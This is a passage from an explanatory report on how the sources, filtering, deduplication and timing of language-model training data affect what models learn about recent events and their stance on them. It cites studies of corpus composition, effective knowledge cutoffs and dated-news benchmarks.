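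By the end of 2021, the same reader would have found the question still open. In March, a joint team from China and the World Health Organization (WHO) called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely, but the WHO's director-general said the possibility needed more investigation. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both hypotheses remained viable, and President Biden ordered an intelligence review. According to the summary published in August, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned toward an animal origin with low confidence, one agency leaned toward a laboratory with moderate confidence, and the others did not choose.

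Later assessments still disagreed. In 2022, two papers in *Science* argued that the earliest cases clustered around the market and that the virus had probably jumped from animals to people at least twice. The US Energy Department in 2023 and the CIA in January 2025 judged a laboratory origin more likely, both with low confidence. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. In June 2025, the WHO's expert group concluded that the available evidence favored an animal source, but it could not rule out a leak without information that China had not provided. In mid-2025, a reader who relied on scientific papers would probably have leaned toward an animal origin, and one who relied on recent US government statements toward a laboratory leak.

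*Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the argument over COVID's origins revived in July 2026 with the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious disease institute. In November, a retired CIA officer challenged the US intelligence office's claim that it could not release more of its records, according to *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026), an article for the campaign group U.S. Right to Know.

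The change since 2020 partly reflects new evidence, such as the analysis of where early patients lived, and partly reflects who was writing, since intelligence agencies and a new US administration became much more prominent. It is hard to say how much each contributed. By mid-2025, nobody had publicly produced either an infected animal from the start of the outbreak or proof that a laboratory had held the virus.

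### Why a month of posts matters less in an old debate

By contrast, judges, doctors, clergy, philosophers and campaigners had written about abortion in the United States for decades before the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to it in June 2022, in a case called *Dobbs*.

Suppose a corpus contains 20 years of text about abortion, written at a steady rate. Another month of posts adds about 0.4%. Even a month with ten times the usual volume would make up only 4% of the new total. If 70% of that month's text supported one side, compared with 50% of everything else, that side's share of the corpus would rise by less than one percentage point. If the posts were instead about an event only a month old, they would be the entire record, and that side's share would be 70%.

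The two kinds of subject overlap, though. *Dobbs* was an emerging event inside a long-running debate. A model with a July 2022 cutoff could have learned arguments about the moral status of a fetus from decades of writing, but it would have had only a few weeks of text about how hospitals were responding to the ruling. The articles studied in *Black Lives Matter in Wikipedia* (2016) also combined the two, because editors covered deaths and protests as breaking news but had to connect them to earlier ones. Writing from an old debate can dilute the early text about a new event, but only on the points they share.

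### Later writers are a selected group too

Later text is not a neutral standard, because the judges, historians and officials who write much of it are no more representative of the public than the people who post first. Wikipedia's restrictions on the Ukraine articles kept out many disruptive accounts, but they also limited editing to people who had already made hundreds of edits.

Later writers also depend on what earlier ones wrote. Ford's study of the Egyptian article gives one example. Another is the White House page on COVID-19, which begins with the March 2020 *Nature Medicine* paper even though the page was written to reject that paper's view. Knowing the outcome can also distort an account. Wikipedia articles tend to make a disaster look more foreseeable after it happens than earlier versions did, although articles on most other kinds of events do not change in this way.

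AI-written text could make the repetition worse. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025, since updated) compares the November 2025 and September 2026 versions of 69 articles in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. The share of sources that were news articles fell by 3.6 percentage points, and the share that were reference works rose by 2.5 points, which looks like the usual move from early reports to settled accounts. But Grokipedia also cites itself. None of the 69 articles did so in November 2025, while a larger set of 1,000 articles from September 2026 contained 269 such citations, including some in the articles on Iran and Israel. A reader who counted these as separate sources would overestimate the support for a claim.

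There is some evidence that Wikipedia's coverage still improves with time. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide to studying the site's neutrality policy, summarizes research showing that the share of sentences without a citation has fallen steadily over the past ten years. It also reports that political bias in articles on US subjects declined during Wikipedia's first decade, and that much of this decline came from new articles that filled gaps in coverage. An event that people no longer write about does not benefit from new articles, even if it happened long before a model's training cutoff.

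## How much social media text is in training data, and how does it get there?

Social media posts can make up most of what people have written about an event but only a tiny part of a model's training data, because developers choose their sources and then discard most of the text they collect. The third claim in the argument is that early text remains after this selection. A few developers publish what their corpora contain, so we can partly check a stronger version of the claim, that models learn about new events mainly from social media.

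### Reddit in two open corpora

The 2024 Dolma corpus included a separate collection of Reddit posts. Soldaini and colleagues counted 89 billion tokens in this collection, or 2.9% of the corpus's 3,059 billion. Web pages from Common Crawl made up 81%. Reddit still supplied about 20 times as much text as Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined. The average Reddit document was about 190 words long, so one-line reactions cannot have made up much of the text.

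Ettinger and colleagues list no separate Reddit source in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, although some Reddit pages may have come in through Common Crawl. For midtraining, the developers picked Reddit communities they considered relevant to academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini rewrite pairs of posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. These questions made up 5.9% of the midtraining mix, or 5.9 billion tokens. That is more than twice the amount of text from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the pretraining mix, but only about 0.1% of all the text in the two stages.

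The questions average fewer than 60 tokens each, which leaves little room for anyone's argument or tone. A commenter's view could still influence which answer the rewritten question treats as correct. But the developers wanted the questions to improve scores on tests of general knowledge, and in a trial run the questions raised the score on one such test by three points. Communities chosen for that purpose are unlikely to be where most people react to breaking news.

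The most recent web pages in Olmo 3's training data also came mainly from sources other than social media. The Common Crawl pages stop at the end of 2024, but the midtraining mix also includes pages that the institute's own crawler collected between September 2024 and June 2025. The crawler worked from hand-made lists of scientific, educational and general sites that the developers considered valuable, and a quality filter then kept less than 3% of what the crawler found.

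### News, comments and blogs in web crawls

These counts miss any social media text inside Common Crawl, which supplies most of both corpora. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted the pages of a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl by topic and type. They had large language models label some pages, then trained small classifiers to imitate those labels across the whole sample.

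They also applied two widely used quality filters to the sample, keeping the top-scoring 30 billion tokens or so from each. The FineWeb-Edu filter predicts how educational a language model would rate a page. The other filter, from DataComp-LM, an open project for comparing ways of selecting training data, gives higher scores to pages that resemble a set of example answers, some from Reddit. The table shows the percentage of text in each category.

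| Category | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Essays, profiles and other long nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
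| *Politics, across all types of page* | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |

Before filtering, news articles and comment pages supply about the same amount of text, each less than a tenth of the total. Personal blogs supply more than both combined, so most of what private individuals contribute to a web crawl is on blogs. The evidence about who posts on Twitter or Facebook may not apply to bloggers.

The comment category is also much broader than social media, since it includes comments under news stories and blog posts, and forums about any subject, as well as Reddit and similar sites. A news story with a long discussion underneath has to count as either news or comments. The classifiers make mistakes too. On pages that the large model had labeled confidently, the small classifier assigned the same type 92% of the time.

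The two filters shift the balance between news and comments in opposite directions. FineWeb-Edu keeps 11% of the text in news articles and 8% of the text on comment pages, which leaves about one and a half times as much text from news as from comment pages. DataComp-LM keeps 6.5% of the text in news articles and about 22% of the text on comment pages, which leaves more than three times as much text from comment pages as from news.

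Suppose that half the text about an event is news and half is comments, that 70% of the comments support a new law, and that the news is evenly split. Support in the unfiltered text is then 60%. If the filters keep this news and these comments at the same rates as news and comments in general, support rises to about 65% after DataComp-LM's filter and falls to about 58% after FineWeb-Edu's, although neither filter uses any information about the law.

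A developer might choose between these filters for reasons unrelated to news, such as test scores. Wettig and colleagues trained a small model on each sample and tested it on nine sets of questions. The average score was 55.1% with DataComp-LM, 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu, and 51.6% with no filter. The difference of less than one point between the two filters could decide which one a developer uses, and therefore whether comment pages outweigh news.

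Choosing the mixture of page types to raise test scores can also cut the share of news. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture that would do best on two of the tests, news articles fell from 9.0% of the text to 3.1%, and comment pages from 8.3% to 6.2%. The tests measure general knowledge and common sense, and tutorials and academic writing help more with these than recent news does.

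The Olmo developers searched for a good mixture of topics, which set how much of their web text would be about politics. A quality filter then ranked political pages against one another. Because the developers did not sort pages by type, the filter determined the balance between news and comments on politics.

These figures do not support the claim that models learn mainly from social media, but they describe whole corpora, not the text about any one event. Comments could be 8% of a corpus and still be 80% of its text about a minor controversy. Wettig and colleagues found that a page's topic was only loosely related to its type, which makes it less likely that comments dominate political pages as a group. Someone could measure the share for a single event by collecting every document about it in an open corpus, such as Olmo 3's public data, and sorting those documents by type.

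### Quotes and links

A social media post can also reach a corpus when somebody else copies it. Reporters often quote a few posts to illustrate public reaction, and those quotes enter the corpus with the news article. If the article shows a post only as a picture, the crawler doesn't save the post's text.

Removing duplicates does little to stop widely quoted posts from being repeated in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues removed repeated passages from their web pages only if the passages were at least 500 bytes long, or about 500 characters of English. A standard post on X has at most 280 characters. If fifty reporters quote the same post in differently written articles, all fifty copies will usually survive, while a similar post that nobody quoted may never reach the corpus. Reporters tend to choose posts that are striking or come from well-known people, so quoted posts are selected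 twice, first by who posts and then by what reporters quote.

Users can also influence a corpus by sharing links. In 2019, Alec Radford and his colleagues at OpenAI wanted to train GPT-2 on web pages that people had found worth reading. They collected the pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, which is roughly a post's upvotes minus its downvotes. After cleaning, the collection, called WebText, had about eight million documents. It included the linked pages but not the Reddit discussions about them.

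With such a low threshold, a handful of users could get a page into the corpus without writing anything. The page itself might be a careful newspaper investigation, but people chose which articles to share, and articles that nobody on Reddit liked were left out. For an event in the last few weeks before collection, all the votes would have been cast within weeks of the event.

### How a filter can carry a community's taste

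OpenAI used WebText in two ways to train GPT-3, which it released in 2020. An enlarged version of the collection supplied about 22% of the text processed during training. OpenAI also trained a classifier to recognize pages that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books, and used it to choose pages from Common Crawl. Reddit users' votes therefore affected the selection of pages that no Reddit user had linked to.

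The DataComp-LM filter works in a similar way, but its examples from Reddit are answers and not links. They come from Explain Like I'm Five, a community where people ask for simple explanations and vote on the replies. The filter works in four steps:

1. Members of the community write answers and vote for the ones they like.
2. Researchers collect highly rated answers as examples of good text, and mix them with examples from other sources.
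3. A classifier learns which words and pairs of neighboring words are more common in these examples than on ordinary web pages.
4. The developer uses it to score billions of pages from all over the web and keeps those with the highest scores.

A page is more likely to be in the final corpus if its author writes the way the community likes, even if the corpus contains none of the community's own posts. For example, a blogger who explains export controls in a friendly, conversational way may get a higher score than a news agency that reports the same facts dryly.

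Filters that prefer a certain style can also favor some groups of people over others. To test this, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and used it to score articles from American high school newspapers in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). Articles from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, were more likely to be rated high quality. The scores did not correlate with how factually reliable a text was.

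Wettig and colleagues, however, describe the DataComp-LM filter's training examples as mostly conversations with GPT-4. The rise in comment pages from 8.3% to 12.4% could therefore come from the Reddit answers, from the chatty style of the GPT-4 conversations, or from both. To find out, someone would have to retrain the filter without the Reddit answers and compare the pages it chose. Olmo 3's filter also uses answers from Explain Like I'm Five, but adds two more collections of chatbot conversations, so Reddit's influence on it may be weaker.

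The shares of each type of page also don't show a filter's whole effect. Wettig and colleagues tested this by copying only the proportions that each filter had produced and choosing pages at random within each category. This reproduced 84% of the improvement in test scores for FineWeb-Edu but only 35% for DataComp-LM, which suggests that much of the DataComp-LM filter's effect comes from choosing between pages of the same type and topic. Two corpora could therefore have equal shares of political comments but contain comments by quite different people.

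Repeating high-scoring text then amplifies the filter's effect. Suppose a developer discards the lowest-scoring 40% of the text on a topic, includes the top 5% seven times (the Olmo developers' maximum) and includes the rest once. The top 5% then makes up 39% of the training text on that topic.

### What Reddit, X and Meta supply to closed models

The companies behind the largest commercial models can use text that open projects cannot get. Fischer (2026) reports in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that Reddit agreed to expand its partnership with Google in 2024, reportedly for $60 million a year, and agreed to a similar deal with OpenAI later that year.

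It is less clear how long these arrangements will last. Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google por culpa de la IA* (2026) reports that Reddit was debating in July whether to renew the Google deal, because AI answers in search results were reducing its visitor numbers. A few days later, Reddit's shares fell 21% after it reported quarterly results without announcing any new data licenses, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). The company still intends to license its content. Fischer reports that its non-advertising revenue, which includes licensing, was $48 million in the third quarter, up 35% from a year earlier.

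Reddit is also making its pages harder to collect without a license. In October 2026, it announced that it would become a mainly logged-in site, partly to stop bots from copying its text, and that tests would start outside the United States by the end of the year. People who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the page they came for, but Reddit has not yet decided what else visitors can see without an account. It told Fischer that most unauthorized copying happens on pages that are open to everyone, so future open crawls may well contain less of Reddit than past ones.

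In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that the company's bots kept collecting its pages after Anthropic said they had stopped. Anthropic disputed the claims. In October 2025, Reddit sued the search company Perplexity and three data-collection firms, which it accused of taking Reddit text from Google's search results. If that accusation is correct, a company cannot fully protect its text by blocking crawlers on its own site.

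X and Meta are in a different position because they both run social networks and develop models. In July 2024, X users noticed a setting, on by default, that allowed their public posts to be used to train the Grok models. X's terms of service have explicitly allowed training on posts since November 2024, and in June 2025 X banned outside developers from training large models on its content. A top Meta executive said in 2023 that the company had trained its assistant on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but not private ones. In 2025 Meta extended this to the public posts of adults in the European Union, who can object.

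As a result, different models may learn about the same event from different groups of people. Grok's developers have the posts on X, Meta has those on Facebook and Instagram, and Google and OpenAI have licensed Reddit's. The users of these platforms differ in age, education and politics.

Contracts and terms of service establish what a company may use, but not how much of it ends up in training. The share of training text that comes from Reddit, X, Facebook or Instagram is not publicly known for any major closed model. A license can also cover showing current posts in answers, which doesn't require training, so the price of the Google deal is a poor guide to how much the models learned from Reddit.

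Reddit has more than 27 billion posts and comments, according to Fischer. Dolma's 377 million Reddit documents are about 1.4% of that, so a developer that licenses Reddit's data could have far more Reddit text than Dolma contains. If the average post or comment is 20 words long, all of Reddit comes to roughly 540 billion words, or about 670 billion tokens. Reddit would then make up less than 7% of a ten-trillion-token corpus, even if the developer filtered nothing out. The share could be larger if posts are longer on average or if the developer repeats them.

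### News sites that block AI crawlers

News can also be missing from training data because publishers keep crawlers out. Many websites have a robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers that the owner wants to stay away from some or all pages. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Nicolas Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, October 2025) compared these files on reputable news sites and on sites known for misinformation. It found that 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, versus 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

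Suppose that 95 of every 100 pages about an event come from reputable sites and five from misinformation sites. If every site that disallows any AI crawler blocked the crawler a developer relies on, about 38 pages from reputable sites and between four and five from misinformation sites would remain. The misinformation sites' share would rise from 5% to almost 11%. This is close to a worst case, because a site that blocks one company's crawler may allow another's.

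Crawlers can also ignore the rules in robots.txt. Common Crawl says its crawler obeys them, and Ettinger and colleagues say the same of theirs. Other crawlers may not, although some sites refuse to send pages to crawlers they recognize. Developers can also pay for the articles, as OpenAI has done through agreements with News Corp and the *Financial Times*. Only the companies that pay get access to the blocked text, so open projects and small developers probably lose the most.

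Blocking affects new events more than old ones. When a newspaper blocks crawlers in its robots.txt file, the pages Common Crawl has already saved normally stay in the archive. Olmo 3's web text comes from 104 crawls, so a newspaper that blocked crawlers in 2024 could still contribute many years of earlier articles on abortion or the death penalty. It would contribute nothing through those crawls about events after the block took effect. News articles probably make up less than 9.0% of newer pages, because the DataComp-LM pages behind that figure date from before 2023, and most of this blocking began later.

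## What does a model know about the months before its cutoff?

The makeup of a corpus shows only what a model could have learned. To find out what it did learn, researchers measure how well it predicts text from different dates, or ask it questions about dated events. The results cover facts rather than opinions. They bear on the second and third claims in the argument, which concern how much of the text on an event is early when collection stops, and how much of it reaches the model.

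### Estimating an effective cutoff

A model whose training data runs to 2023 may have learned most of what it knows about a subject from pages written years earlier. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate the effective cutoff for a source, without access to the training data, by finding the version of the source that the model predicts best.

Their measure is perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts a text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

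perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n* )

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and better predictions give a lower number. A model that gives every token in the text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Models usually predict text better if they trained on it or on something very similar. For example, a page about a football club might name one manager in 2019 and another in 2022. A model that trained mainly on the 2019 page will give the old name a higher probability, so its perplexity will be lower on the 2019 version.

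Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and collected a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, discarded the most extreme values for each month and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point is often broad, so the result is better read as a period than as an exact date.

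The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. As expected, three families of models trained on the Pile had their lowest perplexity on text from that month.

RedPajama, a later open model, was trained on five Common Crawl archives from 2019 to 2023, an older web corpus and a separate copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. But the model best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019, nearly four years before the date of that copy. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

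Cheng and colleagues found a different pattern in news articles. They collected 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. For models whose web data ended in 2020, perplexity on these articles began to rise early that year, consistent with the models' stated cutoff. A news article mostly keeps its original text, while a Wikipedia page exists in dozens of versions. A model can therefore learn fairly recent news about a subject but an old version of its Wikipedia page.

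### Why old versions outnumber new ones

Cheng and colleagues traced the mismatch to two causes. One is that new crawls contain a lot of old text. A crawler in 2023 saves whatever is online then, including copies of Wikipedia pages that other sites made years earlier. The developers of the Falcon models excluded Wikipedia's own site, but their data still contained Wikipedia text from elsewhere. One Falcon model, trained only on web pages, best matched the January 2020 version of Wikipedia.

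The other cause is that software for removing duplicates misses many near-duplicates. Cheng and colleagues found that it had kept both documents in pairs that differed only in spacing, or only in the numbers of their citations. A developer who combines several crawls can therefore end up with several copies of an old page and only one copy of a new page.

Removing duplicates from the training data can also make a model's knowledge older. Pythia, one of the model families trained on the Pile, includes a second set of models trained on a deduplicated version of the corpus. Deduplication removed the deliberate extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. The second set lacks the sharp low point, and its effective cutoff is earlier.

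All of the Wikipedia pages in this research already existed in 2016, so the results concern updates to established subjects. For an article about a new event, the same process could favor the first versions over later ones, because other sites are most likely to copy the article while the event is in the news, and those copies may stay online for years. The Olmo 3 developers keep the latest of several near-identical pages, but this would help only if their software recognized the versions as near-identical. It probably would not match an article that has grown from three paragraphs to thirty with its first draft.

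### Asking models about the news

Perplexity tests require the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which many companies do not release. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions instead. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by story, and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions. They then chose 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week, that nobody could have reliably answered before the event. An example of this type of question is "Who was shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024?"

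The language model that had drafted the questions also compared each answer with the correct one and scored it 0, 1 or 2. The researchers then sorted the scores by event date and used a statistical method to find breakpoints, where the average score changes abruptly.

Claude Sonnet 4, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025, had two breakpoints. It averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main pretraining data may have ended in early 2023 and that the developer then added a smaller amount of newer text. If so, the model would know less about the two years before its stated cutoff than that date implies.

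Refusals make this reading doubtful. The instructions told each model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, and a refusal earned no points. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.7% of the questions in the first period, 46.8% in the second and 95.1% in the third. Dividing each period's average score by the share of questions the model attempted gives about 1.75 for both of the first two periods. The model therefore attempted fewer questions after February 2023, but the answers it gave scored about as well as before.

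This does not show that the model knew both periods equally well. It may have refused more questions about the later events because it had seen less text about them, and so skipped the ones it was most likely to get wrong. But post-training also teaches models when to decline, so a developer can make a model more cautious about recent dates without changing what it learned in pretraining. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates missing knowledge from caution by comparing how often models choose the right answer on 2,226 dated facts with how often they claim to know it.

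The date of the first breakpoint is another reason for doubt. At least a dozen models in the study, from nine developers, have a breakpoint in February 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting most of their data in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or many developers may have used the same public datasets. The December 2024 breakpoint is much more convincing, because it is close to the stated cutoff and almost nothing is left after it.

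The choice of questions also limits the test. They come from 11 British and American news outlets, and about half are from *The Independent* and the *Daily Mail*. On average, ten outlets had reported each story. A good score therefore shows that a model has learned widely reported facts, which it could have learned from news articles, encyclopedia pages or posts that repeated them. The test cannot measure how much a model has learned about controversies that stayed on social media, or which side of an argument appeared more often in its training data.

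### How knowledge fades in newer models

Pęzik and colleagues give monthly scores for newer models on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The table shows how three of these models scored, out of 2, on events in the months before their stated cutoffs.

| Months before the month of the stated cutoff | Claude Opus 4.5 (August 2025) | GPT-5 (September 2024) | Gemini 3 Pro (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
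| 8 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.89 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 1.64 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.46 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

Each month has only about 30 questions, so small differences mean little. The large differences show that a stated cutoff can be a poor guide to what a model knows about the months before it. Gemini 3 Pro does well until two months before its cutoff, then drops steeply. GPT-5's scores decline over about four months. Claude Opus 4.5 scores almost nothing for the last three months before its August 2025 cutoff, but that date may be when its training data ends, not the date up to which Anthropic considers it well informed. Refusals could also explain part of each decline.

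The newest evidence comes from *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which avoids refusals by requiring an answer. It has 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial news and markets in China and the United States, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. For each model, Li, Wan and colleagues fitted a line to monthly accuracy that starts high, slopes down and then stays low. The month in which the line reaches its low level marks the end of most of the model's knowledge of dated events.

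GPT-6 Astra reaches its low level in June 2026, which is later than its stated cutoff but fits OpenAI's report of crawling into May. GPT-5.6 Sol also reaches its low level in June, four months after its stated February cutoff, while Gemini 3.8 Flash reaches it in March, the month of its stated cutoff. A model's knowledge can therefore extend past its stated cutoff or stop short of it.

Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge declines slowly from October 2025 and reaches the low level in June 2026, its stated cutoff. The timing also varies by type of question, with the low level reached in March for market-wide price movements, June for industries and August for economic policy. This may be because many more people write about an interest rate decision than about a month's share prices. Since August is after the stated cutoff, either some later text reached the model or the policy questions were easier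 to guess.

To check whether recent questions were simply harder to guess, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four older models, whose accuracy stayed close to 25%. The declines in the newer models were larger than any change in the older ones. But the evidence covers only finance, and the exact months are uncertain for some models. Repeating the analysis on random samples of the questions gave dates for Claude Haiku 4.5 ranging from July 2024 to April 2025.

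*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already found a gradual decline. Most of the models it tested did better on forecasting questions about events from several years before their release than about events from the 20 months before it. But the study counted back from the release date rather than from the end of the training data, so the 20 months included a period that the models' training data didn't cover, which must explain some of the difference.

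### Which year does a model treat as the present?

A model's answer about its own cutoff is unreliable. Pęzik and colleagues found that Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early, and that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, almost three years before its published cutoff.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found a better clue in grammar. They gave models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and measured the probabilities of the next word. After an early year, "was" and "were" are more likely, and after a late one, "is", "are" and "will". The first year in which the present and future forms together are more likely than the past forms is the model's implicit current year.

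For 13 base models, the year estimated by the grammar test differed from the end of the training data by an average of about 10 months. The Wikipedia perplexity method was off by an average of 2.7 years. The training data for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B ends in December 2023. The perplexity method gives May 2019 for this model, and a version of the grammar test that includes months gives April 2023.

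The two methods measure different things, so the perplexity result is not simply wrong. The perplexity test finds the versions of established Wikipedia pages that the model matches best, and these are often old. The grammar test is closer to finding the latest year that people in the training data wrote about as past. A model could treat 2023 as the present and still describe many subjects as they were in 2019.

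The implicit year also moved during training. In two sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, it was 2021 and 2022 after the main stage of pretraining and 2023 and 2024 after midtraining. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted years and verb tenses in the data for each stage and found a similar shift, so the newer text in midtraining explains much of the change. But the models took on the year of the midtraining data even though midtraining was much smaller than the main stage. This suggests that text from the end of training can have more influence than its volume implies, although the experiment did not test the effect of order separately.

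The researchers also asked models directly what year it was. Base models gave inconsistent answers, which became stable only in post-training. The stated year is easy to change, but a model's language can still reflect an earlier year. When van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model to use a date in its system prompt and then gave it 351 different years, it stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its implicit year matched the prompt in only 1.7% of cases. Prompts worked better on some larger models, but the best result for the implicit year was 53%.

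### Can later training make up for old data?

An experiment in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) suggests that later training cannot fully compensate for old pretraining data. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained four otherwise similar models on web text up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then trained each model further on five tasks with dated material from news, Twitter and science, and tested it on material from different years.

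Models did best when the pretraining text and the test came from about the same time. Each year of difference lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points, even when the later training used examples from the test's year. A one-year mismatch between those later examples and the test lowered scores more, by 2.8 points on average. Scores fell whether the test material was older or newer than the pretraining text, and the 2022 model did worse than older ones on material from the Obama years. But the drop was steeper when the test material was newer, which agrees with what Thomas and colleagues found in models trained on single years.

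These models were small by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. In a smaller model with 20 million parameters, Longpre and colleagues found almost no effect of pretraining date. Larger models may be more sensitive to the age of their data, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The effect in the 1.5-billion-parameter models suggests that a few up-to-date examples in post-training may not replace the broad background on an emerging event that a model gets from months of ordinary text.

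### How much of the text about an event is early?

None of these tests measures what share of a model's training text about an event came from the event's first weeks, or what share came from social media. A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, shows what determines these two shares.

Suppose people produce 100,000 documents about an event in the first month, half of them on social media. After that, they produce 5,000 documents a month, none of them on social media. The crawl and its filters keep 5% of the social media documents and 50% of the others. From the first month, the developer gets 2,500 social media documents and 25,000 others. Each later month adds 2,500 documents.

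Now suppose the developer buys a license from a social media company and can keep 80% of the social media documents, or 40,000. The table compares the two cases and counts everything from the first month as early.

| Time from event to cutoff | Early text, no license | Social media text, no license | Early text, with license | Social media text, with license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 9.1% | 100% | 61.5% |
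| 12 months | 50% | 4.5% | 70% | 43.2% |
| 48 months | 19% | 1.7% | 36% | 21.9% |

How much of the text about an event is early text depends mainly on the event's age. At one month, all of it is, with or without a license for social media text. Access matters more for the share that comes from social media, which is still more than a fifth of the total after four years with the license but never reaches a tenth without it. Open corpora contain little social media text, so they are more like the case without a license.

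The size of the skew depends on whether only social media leans one way or all early text does, a distinction that worries about skewed discussion often miss. Suppose that 70% of social media documents support a new law and that everything else is evenly split. At one month, about 52% of the collected text supports the law without the license, and 62% with it. If reporters and bloggers also lean toward the law in the first month, so that 70% of all early text supports it, the figure is 70% with or without the license, and keeping social media out of the corpus doesn't reduce the skew.

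Missed duplicates would keep the share of early text higher for longer. If the developer unknowingly keeps two versions of every early document and one of every later document, the early share without a license is 67% instead of 50% at 12 months, and 32% instead of 19% at 48 months.

The calculation assumes that people keep writing about the event. It also counts documents rather than tokens, so a book published in the third year counts the same as a single post. Counting tokens would probably reduce social media's share further and give later scholarship more weight.

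### Little text, and nearly all of it early

Almost everything a model can learn about an event close to its cutoff comes from early text, so any slant in that text matters more. But there is little such text, and the benchmark results show that models have often learned much less about the last few months before their cutoff. A model that has barely learned that an event happened is less likely to have picked up the opinions of the people who first wrote about it.

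Crawling takes time, which strengthens both effects. In the invented example without a license, suppose that by the end of the first month the crawlers have reached only a fifth of the early pages they will eventually save. A developer who stops collecting then gets 5,500 documents, all of them early. One who stops 11 months later gets 27,500 early documents and as many later ones. The second developer's model trains on five times as many early documents, but they make up only half of its total.

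Which model would be more affected depends on how models form a stance. If a model mostly reproduces the balance of opinion in its text, the first model would be more affected, because it has no later views to balance the early ones. If a model needs a fair amount of text before it answers consistently, the second could be more affected. In that case, the events most at risk would be several months old at the cutoff rather than several days old, especially if they caused a great deal of argument at first and little careful writing afterward.

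A model whose data ended in June 2026 might recall very little about the suspension of two Claude models that month. A model with data up to the end of the year would probably know the basic facts. But unless people kept writing about the suspension through the autumn, most of the model's training text about it would still come from the first few weeks.

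## Does the mix of voices in training data change a model's stance?

The last of the four claims is that training on early text moves a model's stance. Researchers have studied this in two ways. Some give a model contradictory statements of fact and check which one it learns. Others compare the politics of training text with the models' answers, either by training models on text from different political camps or by measuring the politics of existing training text.

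Results about facts apply only partly to opinions. If two documents give different death tolls for the same event, at least one is wrong. But two documents that judge a new law differently can both be honest records of what people think, and a base model can learn to continue either one in that document's manner. The experiments on facts therefore show which text affects a model most, but not which opinion the model will give when a user asks for one.

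### How a claim builds up during training

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an early open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They added 120 invented passages to the training data, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. Some models were trained on each passage once, some on ten identical copies of it, and some on ten different paraphrases, with exposures 100 training steps apart. After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the key words.

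Each encounter immediately raised that probability, but the gain faded as training moved on to other text. Every doubling of the number of training steps removed about the same share of the gain. Gains therefore accumulate only if the claim appears again before the last gain has faded completely. Chang and colleagues infer that a model will never learn a claim if the gaps between encounters exceed some maximum length, however long training lasts.

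Ten identical copies of a sentence produced larger gains than ten paraphrases of it, but the gains from copies faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were about equal.

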